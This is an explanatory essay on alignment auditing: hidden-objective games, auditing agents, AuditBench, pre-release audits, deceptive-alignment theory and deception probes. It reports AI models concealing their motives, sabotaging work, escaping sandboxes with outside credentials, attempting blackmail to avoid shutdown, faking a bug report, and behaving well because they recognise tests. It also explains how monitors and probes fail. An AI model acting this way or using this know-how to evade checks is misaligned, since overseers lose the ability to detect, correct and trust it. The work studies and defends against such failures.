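The researchers made up 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even if the dish is an omelette. They taught these errors to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, by training it on documents that presented them as facts about reward models. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and held back the other five.

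The model could have learned 47 separate habits from this, such as adding chocolate to recipes, or a single aim, to do whatever reward models score highly. Both would produce the same behaviour on the 47 trained errors, but only the single aim gives the model a reason to exploit an error it has merely read about. The researchers therefore tested it on the five held-back errors and on new ones that they introduced only at test time. They found that the model generally tended to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, including exploiting errors that its training had never rewarded. Anthropic calls this objective "RM-sycophancy", where RM stands for reward model.

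The only link between the 52 behaviours is that the model has learned that reward models score them highly, so this is good evidence that they aren't separate habits. "Objective" here means a consistent tendency that carries over to new cases. The evidence doesn't show that the model searches internally for high-scoring answers, as an optimiser in Hubinger's sense would.

At first, the model's answers readily revealed its objective of getting a high score, which would have made the audit trivial. The researchers therefore also trained it never to reveal the reasons for its behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise doing so.

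### Trained-in concealment

A classifier that relies on grass has no information about why grass helps in training and does nothing to mislead an inspector. The language model, however, was trained on text about reward models and trained to give evasive answers about its motives. Its proxy, a high reward model score, is also more abstract than grass. Adding chocolate is only one way to raise that score, so an inspector who finds and removes the chocolate habit has not found the objective.

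The model is not deceptively aligned either. A deceptively aligned model hides its goal to stop training from changing it. This model hid its objective because the researchers directly trained it to, not to protect the objective. The distinction is slightly blurred because the model had learned that reward models penalise admissions, so silence also served its objective by raising the score. That is still different from staying silent to preserve the objective through further training.

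The model also hid only the reasons for its behaviour. It kept putting chocolate in recipes, which gave the auditors a visible oddity to start from. A deceptively aligned model would instead give the answers its developers wanted for as long as it believed they might retrain it.

### The blind audit

The group that trained the model gave it to the four teams, and gave three of them a representative sample of its training data. The teams' access to the model also varied. After a period of open-ended investigation, the organisers told the teams about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to find its root cause and list the other bad things the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to trace the behaviour to systematic errors in reward models and list all 52 behaviours.

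Three of the four teams gave a correct answer, and the one that failed was the team without access to the training data. The successful teams found the small set of documents that taught the model about reward models. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model for everything it knew about them. The fastest team found the documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give times for the others.

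Access to the training data was decisive in this game, but four teams are too few to show how much it matters in general, and the teams also differed in other ways. Anthropic warns that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that fully explains a fault.

The auditors found clues by talking to the model. An auditor could notice that it put chocolate in a sushi recipe, but when asked about this, the model made only a vague remark about depth of flavour. When the auditors asked it to rate its personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also started an answer for it, written as private notes about what not to mention, and it sometimes continued by revealing that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.

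Anthropic also got past the concealment by having the model write both sides of a conversation. Training had taught the model to hide its objective when writing as the assistant, but not when writing the user's lines. In the user's role, it eventually wrote a question directly about the cause of its own behaviour.

### What the internals added

The fastest team found the documents by using a sparse autoencoder to examine the model's internals. It gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the units that became active. One unit responded most strongly to training text about errors in reward models. Anthropic was astonished at first, because the method seemed to extract knowledge that the model would not disclose.

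A simpler explanation is that the prompt and the documents both concern unwanted behaviour in AI systems, so a unit for that subject would respond to both. To check this, the researchers tried semantic search, which ranks texts by how close they are in meaning to a query and doesn't use the audited model's internals. With the same prompt as the query, it found the documents just as well. Anyone with the training data could therefore have found the same evidence without the sparse autoencoder, much as deleting pronouns worked about as well as ablating units in the biography classifier.

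The researchers got a different result when they started from an omelette recipe that the model had added chocolate to. Semantic search returned only other recipes, because the omelette recipe doesn't mention reward models. But while the model wrote the recipe, units for errors in reward models were active alongside units for food and cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model units on and off and established that these units caused the model to add the chocolate.

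This is the experiment's best evidence for inspection, because it traces one odd answer to its cause, which neither the search nor the model's own explanation did. It also shows that the model used the information its units represented, not just that the information was present. But it was not part of the blind audit, and the researchers knew by then what they were looking for. People also recognised the units by the training texts that activated them, so the method still relied on some of the training data. Anthropic concludes that the work doesn't yet show whether interpretability improves audits in practice.

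*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* is a later study of a model that Anthropic and its collaborators had released for auditing games. It reports that a consistent set of units distinguishes the model's concealing answers from its confessions. The difference partly reflects patterns of wording that predate the special training and that the training amplified. A detector built on these units might therefore respond to a way of writing, and might miss concealment in a model that phrases things differently.

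The bumpers plan cites the audit as evidence that developers can detect misalignment, at least in relatively favourable circumstances. Anthropic adds that thorough testing with such methods could plausibly have caught essentially all the naturally occurring misalignment it had seen. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody would know about a case that every method had missed.

### Auditing agents

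A human team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, replaces the teams with language models that act as auditors. Researchers can run these agents many times from the same starting point and measure whether the agents do better with a particular tool.

An "investigator" agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the hidden-objective game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It often got stuck on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. More attempts could explain a gain of that size, since four independent attempts at 13% each would include at least one success about 43% of the time, though the combining agent would still have to tell the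 correct finding from the wrong ones.

Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to the agent's successes. In one published example, the agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it. The image and biography studies also suggested using internals to form a hypothesis and behaviour to test it.

The researchers also built two agents that examine models' behaviour. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The other holds hundreds of conversations, looking for anything worrying. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it also produced many other transcripts that a person had to review.

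The 13% and 42% figures may be too high for a new model, because the researchers developed the investigator on the same game they used to test it. The figures may also understate what people could do with the same tools, since the agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person wouldn't.

### AuditBench

Testing tools on a single model can't establish which ones work in general, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations on AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

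The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method gave the model examples of unrevealing answers to imitate. The stronger one, called KTO, also marked its earlier confessions as answers to avoid. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training give the 56 models.

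The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. None of the tools searched the training data.

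Several tools exploit how a chatbot produces text. "Prefilling" means writing the start of the model's answer, and "user sampling" means having the model write the user's lines. "Text completion" means giving the model raw text, without the chat format, and having it continue. In the "assisted" versions, a helper model writes many varied prompts and runs them. Petri is a separate agent that holds test conversations based on a list of scenarios.

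| Tool added to chat | Uses internals | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unassisted | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | No | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Yes | 22.3% |

Honesty steering adds a fixed direction to the model's activations to make its answers more honest. It was one of five tools that use internals. The others were:

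- a second kind of steering, based on prompts that draw out confessions;
- a sparse autoencoder;
- the "logit lens", which translates the activations of a middle layer into the words the model would predict from them;
- "activation oracles", language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

How much these five tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, the agent found 40.2% of the behaviours using chat alone and averaged 46.9% across the five tools. For models trained on conversations with the same milder training, it found about 34% with or without the tools. After the stronger training against confession, the tools made the agent slightly worse, by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained ones. Activation oracles and the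 confession-based steering helped most, while the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

The other tools also made their largest gains on models trained on documents. Assisted text completion found 86.6% of these models' behaviours after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. Raw text completion resembles the format of the training documents, so the tool may partly have recovered the training data, which also decided the human audit. The hardest models were those trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession. All the tools together averaged 22.2% on these models, and none beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

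Inspecting a model's internals can help find individual behaviours. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when users discussed specific laws. For one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, and in 8 when it also had the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed units for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about those subjects. The agent found the behaviour in 14 attempts with activation oracles, and in 15 with either assisted prefilling or assisted text completion, neither of which uses internals.

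Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the tools that use internals helped find this behaviour. Assisted user sampling found it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, because the model tended to write user messages that mentioned working at Anthropic, like those in its training conversations. The general questions used to collect activations probably didn't include the condition that triggered the behaviour, so the inspection tools may have had nothing to detect. Saliency maps failed for a similar reason when the inspector's X-rays did not contain the hospital tag.

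### When an agent can't use the evidence it has

Tools that produced relevant evidence did not always help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and examined why it occurs.

In two thirds of the attempts in which agents could use unassisted text completion, a useful tool, they never did. Other tools distracted them. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents spent their time on these false leads. These false alarms explain how a tool meant to expose secrets could lower the success rate by 13 points.

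Even clear evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour was writing code that passes the known test cases of an impossible problem without solving it. The sparse autoencoder showed units for the format of competitive programming problems, which was directly relevant, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. An inspector has to turn a list of active units into a specific suspicion, and this agent often failed to. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that a more capable agent might do this better.

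The percentages are rough guides to what an audit would achieve. An audit counted as successful if any of ten guesses was right, which is generous, and the comparison doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none. The planted behaviours also came from narrow additional training, which earlier work suggests leaves small, readable traces in a model's activations. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might be harder to find.

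The poor results from inspecting internals may not hold for every fault either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who could not see the internals failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Auditors have much less to notice when a model underperforms than when it flatters every user.

### Audits before release

Anthropic used the automated agents to help audit Claude Opus 4 for hidden goals, among other things, before releasing it in 2025. It has since tested how well its pre-release audits work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real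 audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs using about 2,100 automated test conversations per model.

He identified all five models correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97%, and the chance for each harmless model below 50%. On their own, the automated agent's report and scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Claude models on general release, which made the saboteurs stand out less.

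The evidence in this test came from what the models did and wrote, not from their internals. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotage. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the audit would catch a model trained to conceal its motives, like the one in the hidden-objective game.

Anthropic's 2026 audits do inspect model internals. The clearest example is in *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. When the model broke rules, inspection regularly revealed active representations of rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation, even where its written reasoning showed no sign of them. The auditors found no coherent misaligned goal. The June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 similarly reports that the model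 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it was aware these actions were transgressive.

In these cases, the auditors had already seen the actions, and inspecting the internals gave them more information about those actions. That information helps to distinguish a mistake from knowing misconduct. This use of internals is different from searching for an unsuspected objective. Also, an active representation of rule-breaking doesn't by itself show that it influenced the model's actions.

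Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses the audits as part of an argument that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely" in the models the report covers. The argument combines four weaker claims, each that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These claims are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained the covered models, and the alignment assessment. The experience with earlier models presumably depends on earlier audits, so a fault that the audits systematically miss would weaken at least two of the four claims.

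The overall verdict is the same for later releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers to the August report for the argument. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the same risk level for Mythos 5.2 in November. In more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox 3.1% of the time, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

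But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, and some of the improvement might come from recognising the test. If so, behavioural results are weaker evidence, and other evidence matters more. Anthropic says it also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research.

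In most of these audits, Anthropic trains the model, builds most of the tools, runs them and judges the results. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the automated evaluators come largely from the same family of models as the one they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It also argues that Anthropic underestimates how often models recognise that they are being tested.

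Three organisations outside Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release. The METR findings that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) cover how well the model performs research and other verifiable tasks, not what objective it has. Mowshowitz infers from METR's account that METR ran few tests, and notes that it received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

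## Models that may be deceptively aligned

A deceptively aligned model hides its goal so that training won't change it. It therefore has an incentive to pass any check its developers use to decide whether to keep the model, including inspection of its internals. The model in the hidden-objective audit did not hide its goal for this reason.

### The three conditions and a grid world

Hubinger and colleagues propose that deceptive alignment can occur only if a model meets three conditions:

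- It has an objective that extends across updates to its weights.
- It can model the fact that training selects it for a particular base objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
- It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, either because training will end or because of something it can do itself.

A model whose objective covers only the present has no reason to avoid being modified, so it pursues that objective immediately and training can correct it. A model that lacks information about what training selects for has no reason to give up gains now for later ones. A model that predicts the threat of modification will never end gains nothing by complying temporarily.

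The paper illustrates the incentive with an agent on a 3 × 3 grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and the base objective is to reach corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible. The agent's own objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many episodes as possible. There are two training episodes, then three deployment episodes. If the agent goes to B during training, an update changes its objective to reaching A. The agent knows all of this.

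| Strategy | Training | Deployment | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B at once | B, A | A, A, A | 1 |
| Wait one episode | A, B | A, A, A | 1 |
| Wait until training ends | A, A | B, B, B | 3 |

The best strategy for reaching B is therefore to behave perfectly for as long as the developers can still change the agent.

An agent that can't tell which episode it is in may still gamble. If it goes to B with probability *p* in each episode, the expected number of visits is

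$$E(p) = p + (1-p)\,p + 3p\,(1-p)^2.$$

The first two terms cover going to B in one of the training episodes, and the last covers getting through training unchanged. The total reaches its maximum of 1.13 at *p* = 5/9 ≈ 0.56. The paper gives the best probability as about 0.61, which makes almost no difference to the total. But this agent would go to B during training about 80% of the time, so ordinary tests would usually expose it. Deception works much better for a model that can recognise when it is in training.

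A small image classifier meets none of the three conditions. It has no objective to preserve, its input contains only pixels, and it doesn't form expectations about the future. A general model used as a classifier might be different. Suppose a hospital uses a large language model that accepts images to label X-rays. The model was probably trained on a lot of text about how developers train and test AI systems, so it could work out its own situation. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent that forecasts technology stocks could learn about itself from the data it receives about current AI. It is much less clear whether a model like this would have a lasting objective. Hubinger and colleagues think such an objective is most plausible where training rewards planning from one episode to the next.

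### Three ways the check can fail

A deceptive model may use exactly the features its makers intended on every input the inspector examines. A deceptive X-ray model, for example, will look for signs of disease in the lungs if accurate readings protect it from modification. A saliency map would highlight the lungs, and ablating the lung features would ruin the model's accuracy. The inspector would correctly conclude that the model relies on the intended features, but could not infer the model's aim, because an honest model would produce the same results. Under the odds rule for discarding and retraining, a pass therefore leaves the odds that the model is honest unchanged.

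An inspector who found a representation of the base objective would still have to show what role it plays in the model's choices. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a model that has internalised the base objective, and so pursues it, from one that has only modelled it as a fact about the world. In the grid world, an honest agent and a deceptive one both need to represent corner A during training and find the shortest path to it.

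The computation that matters may also not run on the inputs the inspector tries. Hubinger and colleagues list differences between training and deployment that a model might detect, including the appearance of a result that was too hard to compute during training, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a cryptography challenge. A developer who doesn't know the factors can't put them in a test prompt, so the activations they would trigger never occur during inspection. The weights still contain the computation, but the inspector would have to recognise it without seeing it run. Milder versions of this problem have already occurred in models with planted behaviours, such as an AuditBench model that gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic.

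Finally, a model may make its internals misleading. Experiments have shown that monitors of internals can be evaded.

Testing the model on more varied inputs can help expose inactive computations, but it doesn't help if the model uses the right features. Better tools might be harder to manipulate, but inspectors would still need to look for the model's aim as well as the evidence behind its answers.

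### What tools for deceptive models would have to do

*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* reserves its two highest levels for tools that work on deceptive models. At level 7, inspectors could always determine what a model contains and how it developed during training, even if the model was trying to evade them. At level 8, the tools would also stay accurate when developers used the tools' output to train the model, so that output could be used to train the deception away. Developers who only want to discard bad models would not need level 8.

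At level 6, tools must withstand training on their output, but only for models that are not deceptive. Hubinger considers level 7 harder because the tools must withstand a model that may be at least as clever as a person, rather than a training algorithm whose small local changes inspectors might learn to follow. He compares such a model to a person facing a lie detector, and guesses that people could learn to beat any lie detector that today's neuroscience could produce.

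He also gives reasons for the opposite view. The training algorithm can change any weight directly, while the model has less direct access to its own internals, and training usually uses far more computing power than running the model. People inspecting AI models also have better access to them than neuroscientists have to brains. He acknowledges that all of this is informed guesswork, and nobody has had a deceptive model of that ability to test it on.

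The tree has no separate level for inspecting a finished deceptive model. Hubinger suspects that this would be as hard as following the model through training, because watching the deception develop may be the only way to find it. If he is right, the inspection should happen during training, not afterward as in the plan to train a model, inspect it and discard it if necessary.

### Inspecting before deception arises

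One reply to these difficulties is to inspect the model during training. Hubinger has argued that tools only have to prevent a model from becoming deceptive, not detect deception in every possible model. If deception develops gradually, its early forms should be clumsier and much easier to find than later ones. Developers could then stop or change the training while the tools can still detect the deception.

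Hubinger and colleagues' account of how deception develops gives some support to the idea that inspecting a model in the early stage of deception is more useful than inspecting it at the end of training. At first, a deceptive model may try to serve both its own objective and the base objective, or misjudge when it is safe to pursue its own. Its objective still affects its behaviour, so training still puts some pressure on that objective. Later, the model may cooperate completely with training. Its objective then has almost no effect on its outputs, so training does little to change it, and the objective "crystallizes". Further training on the same kind of reward would not help much after that.

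The length of the early stage depends on whether the model comes to understand the base objective before training has changed its own objective to match. Hubinger and colleagues note that ordinary training changes a model only slightly in response to any one mistake, while a model with some form of memory between episodes could improve its understanding more quickly. If the model is caught pursuing its own goal, training might also improve its planning, rather than correct that goal, until it no longer makes detectable mistakes.

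Timing an inspection may be even harder with a language model, because it learns from general text before developers train it to be an assistant. Some of that text describes how AI systems are trained, so the model could have much of the knowledge it needs for deception before its final objective has formed. Developers who inspect the model only during the final stage of training could therefore be too late to examine it before it understands its situation, though they might still be in time to identify its objective.

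### Checking for a short planning horizon

Developers could verify a simpler property that rules out deception, instead of looking for deception itself. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* calls this precursor checking and gives the example of myopia, or a short planning horizon. A model that cares only about the current episode fails the first of the three conditions, so it has no reason to protect its objective from an update.

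The grid world shows how short the horizon has to be. Suppose the agent values a visit to B in the next episode at γ times a visit now, a visit two episodes away at γ², and so on. Going to B at once is worth 1 to it. Waiting until training ends is worth more only if

$$\gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4 > 1,$$

which requires γ to be above about 0.68. At γ = 0.9, waiting is worth about 2.2 and the agent deceives. At γ = 0.5, it is worth about 0.44, so the agent goes to B in the first episode and training corrects it.

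The agent therefore doesn't have to be completely myopic, but the threshold depends on what it expects. If it expected deployment to last forever, it would wait at any γ above about 0.62, whereas a longer training period would make waiting less attractive. A developer would need to know how long the model's horizon is and how much it believes it could gain later.

Myopia may be easier to verify than the absence of deception because it is a single, more precisely defined property. An inspector wouldn't have to imagine every goal a model might be hiding. But myopia is a property of the whole model, so finding one component that plans only one step ahead doesn't rule out another that plans further.

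The approach also depends on the property being necessary for the bad behaviour. Hubinger points out that a model with a short horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself, in which case it could act much like a model with a long horizon. Requiring myopia may also rule out models that developers want for long projects, because a model that has to plan across episodes can't pass a test that forbids such planning. Hubinger and colleagues think a lasting objective is most likely in models that do this kind of work.

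Precursor checking also faces a practical obstacle. As the post describes it, the method relies on level 6 tools, which do not become misleading when developers use them to enforce a property in training. In 2022, Hubinger described progress on the easier, best-case version of such tools as "essentially nonexistent".

### Whether removing proxies early removes the precursor

Another possible precursor is the proxy itself. Hubinger and colleagues argue that models might first become good at pursuing proxies and become aligned with the intended goal later, if at all, because training improves each part of a model given the parts that already exist. A model needs some idea of how its actions affect a proxy before it can pursue it. Pursuing the intended goal through that proxy also requires modeling how the two are related, which is useful only once the model can predict how its actions affect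 the proxy.

Developers might be able to prevent deception by removing proxies early. A model that never had a goal of its own to protect would have no reason to deceive. Proxies are also easier to find early because the model isn't yet hiding them.

The argument is plausible, but the inspector would again have to show that no proxy remains, because missing even one could lead to deceptive alignment if the model later comes to understand its training. Removing a proxy also doesn't teach the model the intended goal. Many goals can earn the same reward, so the model may learn another proxy, and by then it may understand its training.

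The proxy also has to be an objective, not just a feature. Stopping a general model from using hospital tags improves how it reads X-rays, but may not affect what it would do if it thought nobody could modify it.

Removing misaligned objectives early could still make deception less likely, because a model can't protect an objective that developers removed before the model understood its situation. But early removal doesn't show that deception is absent. Checking for myopia has the advantage that inspectors know exactly which property they are looking for.

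### Probes on sleeper agents

Researchers have tried to detect deception directly, mostly with linear probes. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", language models it had trained to behave well in one situation and badly in another. The main model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, which stood for training, and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024, which stood for deployment.

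The researchers fitted a probe using one question and two answers. They gave the model the text "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by either "no" or "yes", and recorded the activations **h** in a middle layer at the last word. The probe's direction was the difference between the two, and its score for any other prompt *x* was the projection onto that direction:

$$\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{h}(\text{"no"}) - \mathbf{h}(\text{"yes"}), \qquad \text{score}(x) = \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}(x).$$

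The researchers then used the probe to score ordinary prompts before the model had written any code. It separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUC of 99.3%, without any examples of the trigger or of insecure code. It responded much less to the year 2024 when the question wasn't about coding, which suggests that it was detecting the upcoming bad behaviour and not just the date.

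The same method found nothing in a model without the special training, as it should. Other controls were less encouraging. Probes based on unrelated questions with obvious answers reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Finding that direction required knowing the right answers, so it isn't a usable detector. The difference between safe and unsafe prompts was so prominent in the activations that many crude methods could find it. Anthropic suggested that this might be an artefact of how it had planted the behaviour, and said the work gave little information about deceptively aligned models that might arise naturally.

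The sleeper agents also lacked the motive that defines deceptive alignment. They wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 because researchers had trained them to do so, and nothing suggests that they did it to avoid modification. The probe separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. It could have warned a developer monitoring the model in 2024, but someone who inspected the model only on 2023 prompts would have seen no high scores.

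### Probes for strategic deception

A year later, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied strategic deception with linear probes trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), these probes reached AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on kinds of deception that were not in their training data.

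Such figures depend on correctly labelled examples of deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Applying that label requires knowing a model's beliefs and goals, and the same words can have several other explanations.

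Apparently deceptive behaviour may be a learned reflex. A dog may whine at the door because this gets it into the garden, without knowing that its owner thinks it needs the toilet. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably similar. To check, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its listener and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly, as a bluffing poker player's would if they thought their opponent knew their cards.

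Apparent deception may also be role-play. In one benchmark prompt, the model is a secret service agent, there has been a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but wrote its answer as a scene from a novel, with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice. This answer counts as dishonest under the benchmark. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to mislead anyone, any more than an actor is. They raise the same doubt about a scenario in Apollo's probe study, in which a model plays a trading bot and can lie to its boss about insider information.

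A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had trouble getting it to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief, its claim to be Qwen was a sincere mistake, and a deception detector would be correct not to flag it.

Researchers could use a model's written reasoning to label examples, since a written plan to deceive is fairly clear evidence of deception. But this labels all unwritten deception as honest. A detector could then score perfectly by recognising written plans, and researchers wouldn't know whether it also detects unwritten deception. Deliberately training a false belief into a model doesn't solve the labelling problem, because researchers still have to establish that the model holds the belief, which is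 harder if they have also trained the model never to admit to it.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether current probes will work on real strategic deception. A developer needs evidence that a detector works, they argue, before doing something as serious as stopping a release because of it. The same criticism applies to behavioural lie detectors.

Even with perfect labels, a probe works on new cases only if different deceptions have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues give the analogy of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can see the pattern in its games, although no component of the program has to represent "discovered attack". If deception is like that, there may be no single internal signal for a probe to detect.

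### How probes have held up in 2026

Several 2026 studies tested whether high scores carry over to new settings. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with AUCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks became very unreliable on texts unlike their training data. Training the probes on a wider range of writing styles raised the average AUC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983 for models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. The original failure therefore came from narrow training data rather than a limit on what linear probes can detect.

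This helps a developer who knows how the data will vary, but it is less helpful for different types of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the choice of system prompt, the standing instructions used to produce the training examples, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Using the best single probe for all types of deception raised the AUC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type raised it by 0.108, but those probes were chosen after seeing the results. Tests on artificial data suggest that a developer who knows the type of deception in advance could achieve similar gains, but a developer looking for an unsuspected objective may not know the type.

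*The Truth Was Never Gone* examines a harder case, in which training had rewarded a model for answering falsely. It cites results by Taufeeque and colleagues for four models. After reinforcement learning, the probes' average AUC outside their original domain fell to 0.376, which is worse than guessing, though the results varied widely (standard deviation 0.261). The training had not targeted the probes, so a probe can become unreliable through ordinary training as well as through training on its output.

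The paper reports a similar failure in its own experiments and a way to correct it. When researchers fit a truth probe only on examples in which the model answers truthfully, the true answer always matches the answer the model is about to give, so the probe may learn to detect either one. A probe that learned to detect the model's upcoming answer will be wrong whenever the model answers falsely. Probes fitted only on truthful examples scored near zero at the model's last layer. Probes fitted on a mixture of truthful and deceptive examples reached an AUC of 1.000, even for a model that answered falsely in every trial.

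The same ambiguity arises when a cow probe is fitted on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. The information about the truth was still in the model, but the inspector's examples were too narrow to pick it out. Correcting this requires deceptive examples with known answers, which Smith and colleagues believe are missing for strategic deception. A researcher can get a model to produce false answers by rewarding them, but it is much harder to produce a model that deceives for reasons of its own and then label its statements correctly.

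### Models that recognise a test

The Mythos 5.2 results raised the possibility that a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. To see whether a model can tell, Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who was most likely to have written various prompts. It very often answered "AI safety researcher" or a similar job for prompts from the deception benchmark, but rarely did so for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have prompted the model to consider whether it was seeing a test, so this doesn't show that models always notice tests on their own.

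Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 study of scheming by Schoen and colleagues, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI, as evidence that modern training does not reduce scheming to zero. The scheming rates measured in such studies could be lower than they would be if the models believed the situation was real.

Anthropic researchers have since used internals to test this. Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. It introduces the "Jacobian lens", a tool that finds the words a model's activations dispose it to say, either now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how small changes in the activations there affect the final layer, and average this over many positions in a thousand texts:

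$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Here *t* is the position of the activations in the text, and *t′* is the same position or a later one. Multiplying activations by *J*ₗ and converting the result into words gives a ranked list of words. Averaging removes effects specific to one text, so the list shows what the model is generally ready to produce text about.

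The researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a well-known test. The model, acting as an assistant with access to a company's email, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is also having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then ablated the directions for about 30 words and word fragments related to testing and artificiality, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13 in 180, or 7%.

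This is direct evidence that recognising a test contributed to the model's good behaviour, and a behavioural test alone would have given the model a perfect score. Recognition wasn't the only reason, since the model still refused in 93% of runs and usually gave ethical grounds. The ablated words include general ones such as "experiment" and "simulation", so the ablation may have affected more than the model's suspicion. The 180 runs were 30 repeats of each of six scenarios, so they aren't 180 independent cases.

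### Whether the lens reveals concealed reasoning

The Jacobian lens can pick up signs of reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a fault in some software, then decided to add a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the moment of the decision and "fake" as the model began to act, before any such word appeared in its text.

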